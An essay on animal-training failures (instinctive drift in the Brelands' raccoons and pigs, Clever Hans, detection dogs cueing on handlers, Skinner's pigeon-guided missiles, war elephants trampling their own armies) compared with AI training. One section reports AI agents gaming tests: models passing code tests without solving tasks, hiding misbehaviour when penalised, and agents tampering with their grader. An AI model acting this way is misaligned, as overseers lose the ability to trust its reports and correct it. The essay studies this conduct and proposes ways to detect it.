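In operant training, the trainer rewards the animal, usually with food, as soon as it does something useful, and the animal then tends to do it more often. Few animals perform a complicated task by chance, so the trainer shapes it by rewarding rough attempts at first and later only better ones. In *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), an account of his wartime project to steer missiles with pigeons, Skinner describes rewarding birds for pecking harder, until they pecked so hard that the base of the beak became inflamed.

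Next the trainer adds a cue, such as a light or a whistle, and rewards the behaviour only when the cue is present. Finally, the trainer makes the rewards rarer. When the food stops, an animal that was fed after an unpredictable number of responses keeps going much longer than one that was fed after every response, because it is used to responding several times without food. Skinner's pigeons learned to track a target for minutes at a time without any grain.

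The trainer sees only what the animal does during training. A dog that sits on command may have learned the word, the hand movement that goes with it, or the habit of sitting in the kitchen where it was trained. The trainer can't tell which until the conditions change.

### Raccoons, pigs and coins

Keller and Marian Breland worked on Skinner's pigeon project and then went into business training animals for fairs, museums and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they describe some failures that their background in psychology hadn't prepared them for.

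One involved a tame raccoon that the Brelands were training to put coins in a piggy bank for a display. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the metal box, pull it out again and clutch it for several seconds. When the Brelands began to require two coins for each piece of food, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. It did this more and more, even though it got no food for it, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

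Pigs did something similar with large wooden coins. At first they eagerly carried four or five coins to the bank for one reward. After some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop each coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands made the pigs hungrier, but the problem got worse. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat in a day.

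The Brelands called this instinctive drift, the slide of a trained behaviour back towards the species' inborn behaviour. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish before eating them, and pigs root for food. Many psychologists now think the reward itself helps cause the drift. The coin comes before food so often that the animal begins to treat the coin as food, which would explain why the hungrier pigs did worse.

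A small change in the surroundings could bring out the inborn behaviour. The Brelands taught chickens to knock plastic capsules off a slide to customers, starting with capsules that lay still. Once the capsules began to roll, about a fifth of the chickens dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor. Other chickens played a kind of baseball by pulling a loop from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, these birds chased the ball all over the field, though nobody had rewarded them for chasing it.

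Sometimes the Brelands could change the job instead. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half the birds scratched at it, so the Brelands added music and advertised the act as a dancing chicken. A bird could make 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a working day of about three hours.

The paper reports experienced trainers' observations, not a controlled experiment. The Brelands picked their examples more or less at random from many failures, and they don't say what share of their 6,000 animals drifted. But they made their living from animals that performed reliably, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian recalls that Skinner at first took the paper as a rejection of his approach, though they later made up. The Brelands still used reward training,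 but they had concluded that a trainer also needs to know what the species does naturally, and that some tasks suit an animal much better than others.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

An animal can also do what the trainer wants for the wrong reason. *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American essay by a former animal trainer who studies how people use AI, gives the example of a dog that learns to treat an oven buzzer as a command too, because the buzzer goes off whenever its owner tells it to sit. The essay advises AI researchers to look for similar accidental signals when a system misbehaves.

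The most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early twentieth century who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when his questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. People who knew the answer made small movements when Hans reached the right number of taps, and his owner had accidentally taught him to stop at that point. Because he relied on these movements, Hans would have been useless for any sum that people couldn't already do.

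The same problem could affect detection dogs, because a handler often has an opinion about where the drugs are. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, recruited 18 handlers, each with a certified drug or explosives dog. Each team searched four rooms twice. None contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. UC Davis (2011) reports that the researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that a piece of red paper marked the target in two of the rooms. To tempt the dogs, the researchers hid sausages and tennis balls in two rooms, one of which also had red paper.

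In 144 searches the handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 searches ended without one. The average number of alerts didn't differ significantly between conditions, although accounts of the study often say that handlers reported more false alerts when they believed a target was present. The clearest difference was in where the alerts occurred. In rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and the paper had more influence than the sausages and balls. The averages may have been similar because the handlers had reason to expect targets in every room, even the one without paper or decoys.

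The study couldn't show how the handlers' beliefs had this effect, because an observer recorded what the handlers reported but nobody analysed what the dogs did. A handler might have looked or pointed at the paper, and the dog might have responded as Hans did. Or the dog might only have sniffed there and the handler mistaken this for an alert. Lit, a former detection-dog handler, wanted to repeat the study with video. According to WSIU, trainers and handlers denounced the study, partly because they felt the researchers had tricked the participants, and she couldn't get them to cooperate with more research. The study also interested lawyers, since an alert can justify a police search. An article from the Animal Legal & Historical Center accepts that the study matters for training but argues that it doesn't justify rejecting alerts in general.

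DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, describe their experiment as the first follow-up. They filmed 20 professional and 39 sport detection teams. Each team searched three areas, and only the first two contained a target. Half of the handlers knew there were two targets and one empty area, and the others did not. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number of targets made no significant difference.

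This doesn't refute Lit and colleagues, because DeChant and colleagues didn't tell any handler where to expect a target. The two groups of handlers also reported similar expectations about the empty area, so the instructions may not have changed what they believed. But even without deception, false alerts were common. The films also showed that when a professional team missed a target, the dog had usually sniffed it for longer than a similar spot nearby, by 9.5 seconds on average. The dog had apparently noticed something but didn't give an alert its handler could recognise.

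An animal can also learn the wrong cue from its trainer's equipment. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 working teams at three sites in the United States. Of the harmless objects in the test, Sharpie markers and anti-static bags caused the most false alerts. Trainers use the markers to label containers and the bags to store explosives, so some dogs may have learned to search for their smell, which would have looked like success during training.

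Testers can prevent some of these errors by controlling what people know. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* defines a double-blind test for a detection team as one in which neither the handler nor the assessor knows whether there is a target or where it is. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, the researchers also told handlers to turn their backs until a light showed whether the dog was right. KUNR (2017) describes an assessor for a police dog association in the Pacific Northwest who watches certification tests through a partly masked window. DeChant and colleagues found no difference in accuracy when the judge knew where the target was, but their judge was a researcher who understood accidental cues. Pfungst also understood such cues, yet he had trouble suppressing the ones he gave to Hans.

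### Earning the reward without doing the work

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the trainer meant to encourage. In a popular story, a dolphin that got a fish for each piece of litter it brought to its keepers learned to tear the litter into smaller pieces to earn more fish. The story is only an anecdote, but ordinary reward training could produce this behaviour without any cunning. If a piece of paper tore by accident and both halves earned a fish, the dolphin would probably tear paper more often.

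Detection dogs provide better evidence, though it is indirect. A trainer wants the dog to alert only to the target's smell, but the dog gets its reward when the handler believes it has found something. In DeChant's experiment, sport dogs' false alerts came on average about 20 seconds later in the search than their correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing after the usual time may alert in the hope of a reward. They say this needs more testing, and there are other possible explanations, such as an impatient handler.

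The handlers' expectations may not fully explain the false alerts. Eight sport handlers knew there were two targets and had already found both, yet two of them still reported an alert in the empty area. They may have forgotten the instructions, or the dogs' behaviour may have persuaded them to ignore what they knew.

A trainer can respond by having dogs search empty rooms and rewarding them when they correctly find nothing. DeChant and colleagues saw no clear benefit among teams that said they practised this way, but the sample was small and the data depended on what handlers remembered.

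Penalising false alerts more heavily may also make a dog miss more explosives, by discouraging it from alerting when it is unsure. In Karpinsky's study, the site whose teams found the most explosives also had the highest false alert rates, 13% in the standard tests and 15% in more realistic ones. This suggests that the teams there were more willing to call an alert, and not necessarily better at telling explosives from other smells.

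### Jobs that differ from the training

The best-known story about training that failed in use is poorly supported. Popular accounts say that in the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to run under tanks with explosives on their backs. Because the dogs had practised with Soviet tanks, some supposedly ran under those in battle instead of the German ones. Skinner mentions the dogs only as a rumour, and his account doesn't mention them choosing the wrong tanks. The failure is plausible, since a dog might well prefer a tank that looked and smelled familiar, but establishing how often it happened would require training or battle records.

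Confusing its own side with the enemy is a dangerous error only if an animal's job requires it to tell them apart. Skinner repeats another story in which the job didn't require this. The British were said to have released food from their own submarines in the First World War so that gulls would learn to follow submarines. The gulls followed both British and German submarines, which suited observers on the shore who only wanted to know where submarines were.

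A better documented failure happened at a present-day security agency, where two certified dogs sniffed a suspicious bag in an open field and didn't alert to the 13 kilograms of explosive inside. The agency had normally trained its dogs with only 30 grams of a similar explosive. In *Case Study*, Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021) analysed tests that the agency later ran with all seven of its dogs.

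| Test | Dogs' response |
|---|---|
| Bag with the usual 30 g training sample, in an open field | 7 of 7 alerted |
| Bag with the 13 kg of confiscated explosive, in an open field | 2 of 7 alerted |
| 30 g of the confiscated explosive, in a row of boxes | Alerts in 10 of 14 trials |
| The 13 kg again, after training on 30 g of it: first trial | 3 of 7 alerted |
| Second trial | 5 of 7 alerted |
| Third trial | 6 of 7 alerted |

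Every dog found the usual sample in the open field, so the setting wasn't the problem. The two dogs that alerted to the 13 kilograms also alerted to at least one bag containing only newspaper, so they may have been guessing. The new explosive was a little harder to recognise, but the quantity seems to have mattered more. A larger amount isn't necessarily easier to find, because a much stronger smell can also be a different smell, at least to humans. The agency had chosen small samples partly for safety, and nobody had noticed how this affected the dogs. The exact proportions are uncertain with only seven dogs, but it is encouraging that they improved once trainers rewarded them for finding the large quantity.

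Packaging can have a similar effect. At one of Karpinsky's sites, the teams searched for explosives in taped boxes that also held packing material and office supplies. On the first day they found one of the explosives 5% of the time. Many handlers said they didn't normally train with closed boxes. The next day, fewer teams took part, and they found it 67% of the time. At another site the researchers folded the boxes shut without tape and left out the packing, and the teams found the same explosive 70% of the time on the first day. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* reports that less than a day of structured training may help, although simple repetition could explain part of the improvement.

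The handler can also change. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs found significantly fewer targets with a second handler than with the first, and three didn't work for the second handler at all. A handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasts dogs with guns, which fire the same for anyone. A team's test result therefore applies only to the dog and handler who took the test together.

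Targets are also much rarer in real searches than in tests. Suppose a dog detects 90% of bombs and alerts to 10% of harmless bags. If half of the bags in a test contain explosives, nine out of ten alerts will be correct. If only one bag in 1,000 does, the dog will usually find the one bomb but will also give about 100 false alerts for every 1,000 bags, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct even though its skill hasn't changed. Dogs may also perform worse when targets are rare. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explosives dogs searched and alerted less in places where they had learned not to expect a target.

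### Pigeons that kept pecking

Skinner's missile project, which Darling treats as a forerunner of autonomous weapons, shows that training can hold up well when the trainer prepares for changes. Work began in 1940, before the United States had a suitable missile. In the first version, a pigeon steered by moving its head, but the way it naturally pursued a target didn't suit a missile's likely path. In the later design, a lens in the missile's nose projected an image of the target onto a screen in front of the pigeon. The pigeon earned grain by pecking at the image. If the image moved off centre, the pecks opened air valves unevenly, and the difference in air pressure sent a correction to the steering system.

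Skinner's team put three pigeons in the missile's nose, each with its own screen. According to MIT Technology Review, two of the three had to agree before the missile would change course. If each pigeon is on target 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, at least two of the three will be on target with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. With seven pigeons, a majority would be on target about 99.7% of the time. But voting doesn't protect against a mistake the birds share, such as treating a cloud as a ship.

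The three birds could also disagree without any of them making an error. If a missile was falling towards two ships, the pigeons might choose different ones. The team therefore developed a way to punish a bird that disagreed with the other two, and Skinner reports that it would switch to the majority's target immediately. This made the birds agree, but it didn't ensure that they chose the ship their commander would want.

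The team trained the pigeons to ignore patches that represented clouds and anti-aircraft fire. It also tested them with pistol shots, vibration, extreme temperatures, changes in air pressure and the forces of a simple centrifuge. One bird held its aim on a street corner in an aerial photograph for five minutes, even though pausing for a second or two would have lost the target. In a simulator that tilted and turned like the missile, three birds together followed a target as it moved across a wall.

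The most impressive test was unplanned. Skinner brought a committee of leading scientists a pigeon in a closed box with a small viewing tube. There wasn't time for everyone to look through the tube, so he had to open the box. Bright light nearly washed out the image, strangers leaned in, and the bird had been in its harness for 35 hours. It still pecked steadily at the target. When somebody blocked the projector, it stopped, then resumed as soon as the image returned. The committee was amused, and the government cancelled the project.

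Skinner kept thirty of the birds, and after six years without practice they still struck the right target immediately. When the Navy later restarted the research, its tests found that a single pigeon sometimes lost the target, but Skinner thought a group of three or seven would be about as reliable as other guided missile parts of the time. No pigeon ever steered a real missile to a target, so the evidence comes from simulations, and most of it comes from Skinner, who wanted the project to succeed.

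The task also suited the animal unusually well. A pigeon pecks at small objects to eat, so instinctive drift would mostly have led it towards what the trainers wanted, and the flight would have lasted only minutes. By contrast, the Brelands' pigs had to do something unnatural for months, and the agency's dogs had to recognise a target unlike anything in their training.

### How working dogs do in tests

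Organisations that use detection dogs try to choose suitable animals before spending money on training them. *Defining the Characteristics of Successful Biosecurity Scent Detection Dogs* explains that a dog has to ignore distractions, remember what it is looking for and still respond to its handler, and that dogs that can do this aren't always easy to identify. A training school's pass rate therefore reflects how well it selects dogs as well as how well it trains them. The pass rate also doesn't show how graduates will cope with conditions the school didn't test.

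Karpinsky and colleagues tried to measure that directly, using dogs already working for police forces, government agencies or private companies. They applied a national standard that requires a team to find at least 90% of the explosives while giving false alerts on fewer than 10% of the other items. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met it. The best team found 88% of the explosives with a 6% false alert rate, seven others found more than 70%, and fifteen found less than 35%.

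These results may make the dogs look worse than they are. The days were long, often hot, and included tests that other certificates don't include. Four of the six explosives are hard for teams to obtain for practice, and at two sites detection of some explosives rose sharply on the second day, so unfamiliarity may have lowered some scores. It can't explain all the results, because at the third site detection of one explosive fell from 92% to 35% from one day to the next. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, said in FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* that she didn't consider the standard too high and that handlers needed better support.

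Teams that did well on the standard tests generally also did well in realistic searches, such as checking luggage or the inside of a vehicle. The eight best teams found an average of 79% of the explosives in the standard tests and 86% in the realistic ones. A formal test can therefore help predict performance in the field, provided it includes the kinds of target and packaging the dogs will meet there.

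### Reward hacking in AI

Developers also reward AI agents for results. In the 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that Lo and Zhao cite, models earned rewards when the computer code they wrote passed automatic tests. Some learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem. A detection dog does something similar if it learns that it can earn a reward by alerting when it can't find a target. In both cases, training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, and the trainer has rewarded a sign of success because success itself is harder to check.

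Animals can also learn to hide misbehaviour when penalised, as those models did. An owner who scolds a dog for taking food from the table may only teach it to take food when nobody is in the room, because a penalty can discourage only what the trainer can detect. Neither the dog nor the models need to have planned the deception, though the models could put a plan into words.

Animals and neural networks can also learn to rely on the wrong cues in much the same way. The image networks that Ilyas and colleagues studied relied on patterns that happened to go with the right answer in their training pictures, just as some dogs may rely on the smell of a Sharpie. To correct this in either case, a trainer can vary everything except the feature that should matter, then test with examples that lack the wrong cue.

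Instinctive drift only looks like reward hacking, because the raccoon lost food by rubbing its coins, whereas a model that cheats on a test gains reward. A language model has no feeding instinct to interfere with its work. It might fall back on habits from the human text it first learned from, but that would be a looser parallel. The pigs also got worse over weeks of practice, and a model whose internal numbers stay fixed after release can't deteriorate that way. If it behaves worse in use, the cause must be the new situation or what the model has read during the task.

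The comparison with Clever Hans also fails for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Like Hans, they paid attention to the examiner as well as the question. But Hans learned from cues that people gave him repeatedly while he earned rewards, whereas the agents tried to understand or tamper with their grader. An animal usually has to find a trick by accident before a reward can strengthen it, so a trainer can often notice the trick while it is still rare. An agent that can reason about how its grader works may find a trick without ever having been rewarded for it.

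Much as trainers use empty rooms, researchers can test for some of this by giving an AI agent a task that has no honest solution, such as writing code that must pass two contradictory tests, and seeing whether the agent reports the contradiction or claims to have succeeded. Since a capable system may recognise an obvious test, researchers would have to mix such tasks with ordinary work. They would also have to reward an honest report of failure at least as much as a false claim of success.

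## War elephants that turned on their own armies

Some writers now use war elephants as a model for autonomous weapons. A war elephant that stopped obeying could trample soldiers on its own side, even with an experienced mahout on its neck, whereas a detection dog that alerts to a harmless box usually wastes only a few minutes. War elephants are therefore a severe test of the claim that an agent without moral understanding is safe enough under human supervision. Their supervisors were specialists who rode the animals into battle and risked their own lives if they lost control.

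### Catching, taming and driving elephants

Megasthenes, a Greek ambassador to the Indian king Chandragupta around 300 BC, described how hunters caught wild elephants. They dug a wide ditch around a patch of open ground, left a single bridge across it and put a few tame females inside. Wild elephants crossed at night to join the females, and the hunters then removed the bridge. After hunger and thirst had weakened the captives, riders on tame elephants fought them to exhaustion and tied their feet. Trautmann (2025) points out in *Alexander and the Elephants* that Megasthenes' book survives only in fragments, mostly paraphrases by later writers who may have altered it.

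Few people outside India knew how to tame and drive elephants. Alexander recruited Indian hunters and had about 200 elephants by the time he left India. After his death, his officer Ptolemy ruled Egypt but couldn't get elephants from India because a rival controlled the land route. The Ptolemies therefore caught African elephants in Nubia, using Indian methods and staff. Greek speakers came to call any elephant driver an "Indian", wherever the driver was from.

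People seldom bred elephants, because catching them was cheaper. According to ACOUP, the ideal war elephant was a male about 40 years old. A female carries one calf for nearly two years, and a breeder would then have had to feed the calf for decades before it was ready to fight. A large elephant weighs about 5,000 kilograms, compared with 750 for a heavy draught horse. Catching an adult avoided the cost of raising it, but elephants were still costly to keep and train. Spicer argues in *The Second Punic War and the Ineffectiveness of Hannibal's War Elephants* that Carthage would have done better to spend the money on infantry, weapons and food.

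Adult males were also dangerous to keep. About once a year they go through musth, a period when they become more aggressive and more interested in mating. Armies valued musth, and ACOUP reports that Indian handlers used diet, alcohol or other intoxicants, and training to bring it on before a battle. So even if armies had bred elephants, they would hardly have selected for docility, as the Novosibirsk team did with its foxes.

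In 2019, ACOUP put the number of people killed by elephants in India at several hundred a year. That total doesn't separate captive elephants from wild ones, so it can't show how well handlers control tame elephants. Judging that would require knowing how many people captive elephants kill, how many captive elephants there are, and how much time they spend near people.

Some modern evidence about what frightens captive elephants comes from a 1936 study by the physiologist Francis Benedict, who drew partly on conversations with American circus staff. One circus had two keepers watch its 34 elephants all night, and a keeper feared that a loose zebra could make them pull up their stakes. Before a thunderstorm, the staff of another circus lined up its elephants side by side, with a calm elephant at either end and a man holding a hook at each elephant's head. The elephants went on eating their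 hay. Trautmann concludes that elephants panic mainly at unfamiliar noises and at things happening behind them, and that good handling can often prevent it. But circus elephants were nearly all female, and they weren't being attacked in battle.

### What elephants did in battle

An elephant could kill soldiers with its tusks, feet and trunk, but ACOUP argues that its main value was the disorder it caused. Heavy infantry depended on standing close together, and men who moved aside to avoid an elephant left gaps that the infantry behind it could attack through. Horses that weren't used to elephants usually refused to go near them. At Ipsus in 301 BC, a line of elephants kept the cavalry of one of Alexander's successors from returning to the battle, and his side lost.

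Elephants were most useful on level ground with other troops to support them. In 256 BC, during Rome's first war with Carthage, a Roman army landed in North Africa. It defeated the Carthaginians at Adys, where they had camped on a hill too steep for their elephants to be useful. Carthage then gave command to Xanthippus, a Spartan mercenary, who fought the next battle on a plain near Tunis in 255 BC. He put nearly 100 elephants in a single line, with infantry some distance behind them and cavalry on both wings.

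The elephants crushed the first Roman ranks, but the formation was deep and held for a while. Romans who got past the elephants met fresh Carthaginian infantry in good order, while the cavalry surrounded the rest. Of the roughly 15,500 men Rome had left in Africa, about 2,000 escaped and 500 were captured. The Greek historian Polybius says most of the Romans who died were trampled by the elephants. This is compatible with ACOUP's emphasis on disorder, because surrounded men could no longer get out of an elephant's way.

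### Twelve battles from ancient texts

Most surviving accounts of elephant battles are by Greek and Roman historians, many of whom lived centuries after the battles. *The Elephant in Rome*, an essay on elephants in Roman wars and public shows, collects passages from Polybius, the biographer Plutarch and others. Arrian's *The Anabasis of Alexander* describes the battle at the Hydaspes. The Roman historian Livy covers the Trebia and the Metaurus. Appian, a Greek historian of Rome's wars, is the source for Numantia (in *Wars in Spain*), Zama (in *Punic Wars*) and Magnesia. *The African War*, by an unknown author on Julius Caesar's side, describes Thapsus.

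| Battle | Ancient source | Elephants | What set off any panic | Whom the elephants harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydaspes, 326 BC | Arrian | About 200, Indian | Wounds, loss of drivers, too little room | Both sides, and later mostly their own |
| Heraclea, 280 BC | Plutarch and others | 20, Greek | A wounded elephant's trumpeting, after the Romans had fled | Romans |
| Asculum, 279 BC | Plutarch | 19, Greek | No panic reported | Romans |
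| Beneventum, 275 BC | Plutarch and others | Uncertain, Greek | A javelin wound to a young elephant, whose mother ran to defend it | Their own side |
| Tunis, 255 BC | Polybius | Nearly 100, Carthaginian | No panic reported | Romans |
| Panormus, about 250 BC | Polybius | Up to 140, Carthaginian | Missiles | Their own side |
| Trebia, 218 BC | Livy | Up to 37, Carthaginian | Wounds | Rome's Gallic allies, after nearly turning on their own side |
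| Metaurus, 207 BC | Livy | 10, Carthaginian | Noise and heavy fighting | Romans at first, then their own side too |
| Zama, 202 BC | Appian | 80, Carthaginian | Missiles and stab wounds | Roman infantry, and in other accounts Carthaginian cavalry |
| Magnesia, 190 BC | Appian | 54, Seleucid | Missiles | Their own infantry |
| Numantia, 153 BC | Appian | 10, Roman | A falling stone | Their own side |
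| Thapsus, 46 BC | *The African War* | At least 64, in the army opposing Caesar | Arrows and slingstones | Their own side |

The elephants in these accounts were mostly hurt or frightened and trying to get away, and none is described as deciding to change sides. Armies usually put elephants in front of their own infantry, so an elephant that turned round to flee ran into its own men.

This happened quickly at Numantia, a town in Spain. The Roman commander, Nobilior, hid ten elephants behind his troops and revealed them once the fighting began. The townspeople had never seen elephants, and they and their horses fled inside the walls. Nobilior followed them. Then a large stone fell on one elephant's head, and it cried out and turned on the Romans. Its cries set off the other elephants, the Romans ran, and the defenders came out and attacked them. About 4,000 Romans died. Appian adds that some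 people call elephants "the common enemy, on account of their fickleness". The elephants apparently killed only some of the dead, but they broke up the Roman formation so that the defenders could attack it, as they were supposed to do to the enemy.

Because panic spread, a large group could be less reliable than any one elephant in it. Suppose, for illustration, that each elephant has a 2% chance of panicking in a battle, and that one panicking elephant always sets off all the rest. With n elephants, the chance of a general panic is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten elephants and 80% for eighty. Panic didn't always spread so completely, and the circus staff who put calm elephants at the ends of a line were trying to contain it. But adding elephants made a panic more likely to start, even as it made a charge more powerful.

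### Why the table is not a fair sample

The elephants seriously harmed their own side in eight of the twelve battles, if one accepts the accounts in which some of Hannibal's elephants ran into his cavalry at Zama. They also became confused at Heraclea and nearly turned on their own side at the Trebia. The true failure rate was probably lower than two thirds, because historians had more reason to describe a battle if the elephants stampeded. If there were another 28 battles in which elephants caused their own side no trouble, the rate would be 20%.

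The table also leaves out cases where elephants prevented a battle. In 326 BC, Alexander's army refused to march any further east after hearing that the Nanda kings of the Ganges valley had 3,000 or 4,000 elephants and a huge infantry. After Tunis, Roman commanders in Sicily refused for about two years to fight on level ground because they feared the elephants. In both cases, the army that owned the elephants succeeded without losing any. The table also omits some ordinary successes, such as the Romans' use of 20 elephants to help break up the Macedonian formation at Cynoscephalae in 197 BC.

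Trautmann suggests that Roman opinion may have biased the ancient sources. The Romans came to believe that elephants were more dangerous to their own side than to the enemy, and stopped using them after Thapsus. All five surviving histories of Alexander were written after that. In one of them, Quintus Curtius Rufus has Alexander tell his troops that he despises elephants because they do more damage to their own side. Alexander worked hard to collect elephants, and no other surviving history reports the remark, so Trautmann thinks Curtius attributed a later Roman opinion to him. The other writers may have done something similar less obviously. If so, modern historians who counted stampedes in these texts found a pattern that the writers had partly created.

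This is a good reason for caution, but it can't account for every failure. Polybius, writing in the second century BC, about a century before Thapsus, reports that the elephants at Panormus trampled the Carthaginians. Trautmann also finds no clear trace of the Roman belief in Arrian's account of the Hydaspes. That reading seems too generous, because Arrian writes that elephants in a confined space hurt their friends as much as their enemies, and that the Indians retreating among them eventually suffered more than the Macedonians. Arrian does support Trautmann on the cause, since he writes that Alexander's cavalry had driven the Indian horsemen back among the elephants, where neither had room to move.

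The numbers are also unreliable. Polybius says 140 elephants arrived in Sicily before the battle of Panormus, while the later historian Eutropius says the Carthaginian commander had 130 and Rome captured 26 of them, according to Dickinson College Commentaries. Other ancient writers give figures from 60 to 142 for the captured elephants that Rome displayed. The History Herald describes an argument that Hannibal's 80 elephants at Zama may be fictitious, because Carthage had no regular standing army and would probably have sent trained elephants to an earlier battle if it had any.

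The table shows that elephants turned on their own side repeatedly over almost three centuries, in Indian, Greek, Carthaginian, Seleucid and Roman service. Neither one incompetent army nor a freak accident can account for all the failures. Historians can't calculate a failure rate, though, without a list of every battle in which an army used elephants, including those in which the elephants didn't turn, and no such list survives.

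### The chisel and the mallet

The Carthaginians had a last resort for an elephant that nobody could control. In 207 BC, Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal was leading an army through Italy to join him when two Roman consuls caught him at the river Metaurus. Hasdrubal had ten elephants, according to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*. Livy writes in *Book 27* of his history of Rome that their first charge threw the front Roman ranks into confusion and forced them back. As the fighting and shouting grew, the drivers lost control, and the elephants rushed about between the armies "just like ships drifting rudderless".

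Each driver carried a carpenter's chisel and a mallet. When his elephant ran wild among Carthaginian troops, he put the chisel between its ears, where the head joins the neck, and drove it in as hard as he could. Livy calls this the quickest known way to kill an elephant once there was no hope of controlling it, and he credits Hasdrubal with introducing it. He says drivers killed more elephants in the battle than the Romans did. Livy wrote almost two hundred years later, so the details may be wrong, but the method is at least physically plausible, since the driver sat within reach of the right spot.

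The chisel worked only while the driver was alive and still on the elephant. At the Hydaspes, Macedonian javelins had killed most of the drivers by the time the elephants were trampling everyone nearby. A Carthaginian army with the same losses could not have used most of its chisels. The driver also needed both hands to use the chisel, which would have been difficult on an animal that was running and turning. An elephant was most likely to turn on its own army when enemies were throwing things at it, which was also when they were most likely to hit the driver.

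Drivers also had trouble judging when to kill a frightened elephant. It might calm down or run in a harmless direction, so a driver who struck at once could waste a valuable animal. If he waited until he was certain, it might already be among his own infantry. At the Trebia, Hannibal's elephants had begun to rush at their own men when he had them driven to the other end of the line, where they routed Rome's Gallic allies. If the drivers had used their chisels at the first sign of panic, Hannibal would not have had that success. Spicer cites the historians Michael Charles and Peter Rhodan, who nevertheless think the elephants came perilously close to disaster there.

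An army that used the chisel always lost the elephant, which had taken years to acquire and train. The driver had to kill an animal he had worked with, and because he was sitting on it, several tons of elephant then collapsed under him in the middle of a battle. Killing the elephant also didn't help the men it had already trampled. Livy doesn't say how many drivers survived, or whether any refused to strike.

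The chisel probably limited the damage at the Metaurus, but it didn't save Hasdrubal's army. The consul Nero led some of his troops behind the Roman line and attacked the Carthaginians from the flank and rear, and Hasdrubal died in the fighting. It would be unfair to blame the elephants for most of the defeat. Still, the chisel doesn't prove that the drivers were in control, because they needed it when the hook, the voice and years of training had stopped working.

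Drivers could sometimes withdraw an unmanageable elephant instead of killing it. In Appian's account of Zama, the elephants on the wings became unmanageable after repeated wounds, and their drivers took them out of the fighting. This saved the animals and probably some soldiers, although Hannibal could no longer use the elephants. A safe way to withdraw a frightened elephant was more useful than a reliable way to kill it, but it required open ground and an elephant that still responded a little to its driver.

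### How opponents learned to cause the failure

The first soldiers to face elephants often did not know how to fight them. At Heraclea in 280 BC, Roman horses bolted before they got close, frightened by the elephants' size, smell and trumpeting. A year later at Asculum, the Romans brought 300 ox-drawn wagons with swinging poles, fitted with spikes, scythes and burning grappling hooks to push into the elephants' faces. The elephants still did great damage, and the Romans lost. By Beneventum in 275 BC, Roman soldiers had learned to stand their ground and wound the elephants until the animals turned back.

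Missiles became the usual method because soldiers could hurt an elephant or hit its driver while staying out of reach of its trunk. The late Roman military writer Vegetius recommends using slingers against both the drivers and the soldiers in the towers on the elephants' backs, and calls this the best and safest method. Once the driver was dead, he could no longer command the elephant or stop it in an emergency. At the Trebia, Roman light troops stabbed the elephants under the tail, where the skin is softer.

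At Panormus in Sicily, the Roman commander Caecilius Metellus used a ditch to stop the Carthaginian elephants where his soldiers could hit them. History of War describes how he kept his main force inside the town and sent light troops to harass the Carthaginians as they crossed a nearby river. As he had expected, the elephants chased these troops back to the ditch outside the walls. Soldiers in the ditch showered the elephants with arrows and javelins, and HistoryNet reports that the animals panicked and turned on the Carthaginian infantry. The elephants were obeying their drivers when they ran into the trap, and Metellus had relied on them to attack whoever was in front of them.

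Defenders could also hide the obstacle. In about 318 BC, an army with many elephants attacked the Greek city of Megalopolis. One defender, Damis, had fought alongside elephants in Asia and knew how they moved. He buried wooden frames with upright spikes where the elephants would advance. The spikes crippled some elephants, and other elephants killed many of their own side. Trautmann suspects that the Roman belief about elephants may have influenced this last detail, because the surviving account comes from a later writer.

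Noise could also frighten elephants, though the most famous story about it is doubtful. Polyaenus, who wrote about military tricks more than four centuries after the event, says that the defenders of Megara covered pigs in pitch, set them on fire and drove them at the attackers' elephants, which scattered at the shrieking. Armies supposedly responded by keeping pigs with young elephants to get them used to the sound. Even if the story is false, getting an animal used to a noise in advance is sensible training. Skinner similarly fired pistols near his pigeons.

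At Zama, Scipio let the elephants pass through his army instead of trying to stop them. Roman infantry normally formed up with the gaps in one line covered by the units behind. Scipio lined up the units directly behind one another, which left straight lanes through the whole army. An elephant that met a wall of spears with an open lane beside it would tend to take the lane. He told his men to step aside, throw javelins and cut the tendons in the elephants' legs. He put horses that were already used to elephants on the wings and kept the others at the back.

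Appian's account complicates the usual story of the lanes. He says the elephants in the centre trampled Roman infantry whose heavy armour made it hard to dodge, until Scipio had Italian horsemen dismount and stab the animals. Spicer describes other elephants running into Hannibal's cavalry on both wings. HistoryNet adds that neither the elephants nor their mahouts had much experience. Scipio may therefore owe part of his success to the poor training of Hannibal's elephants and mahouts, and the battle can't show how well the lanes would have worked against well-trained elephants.

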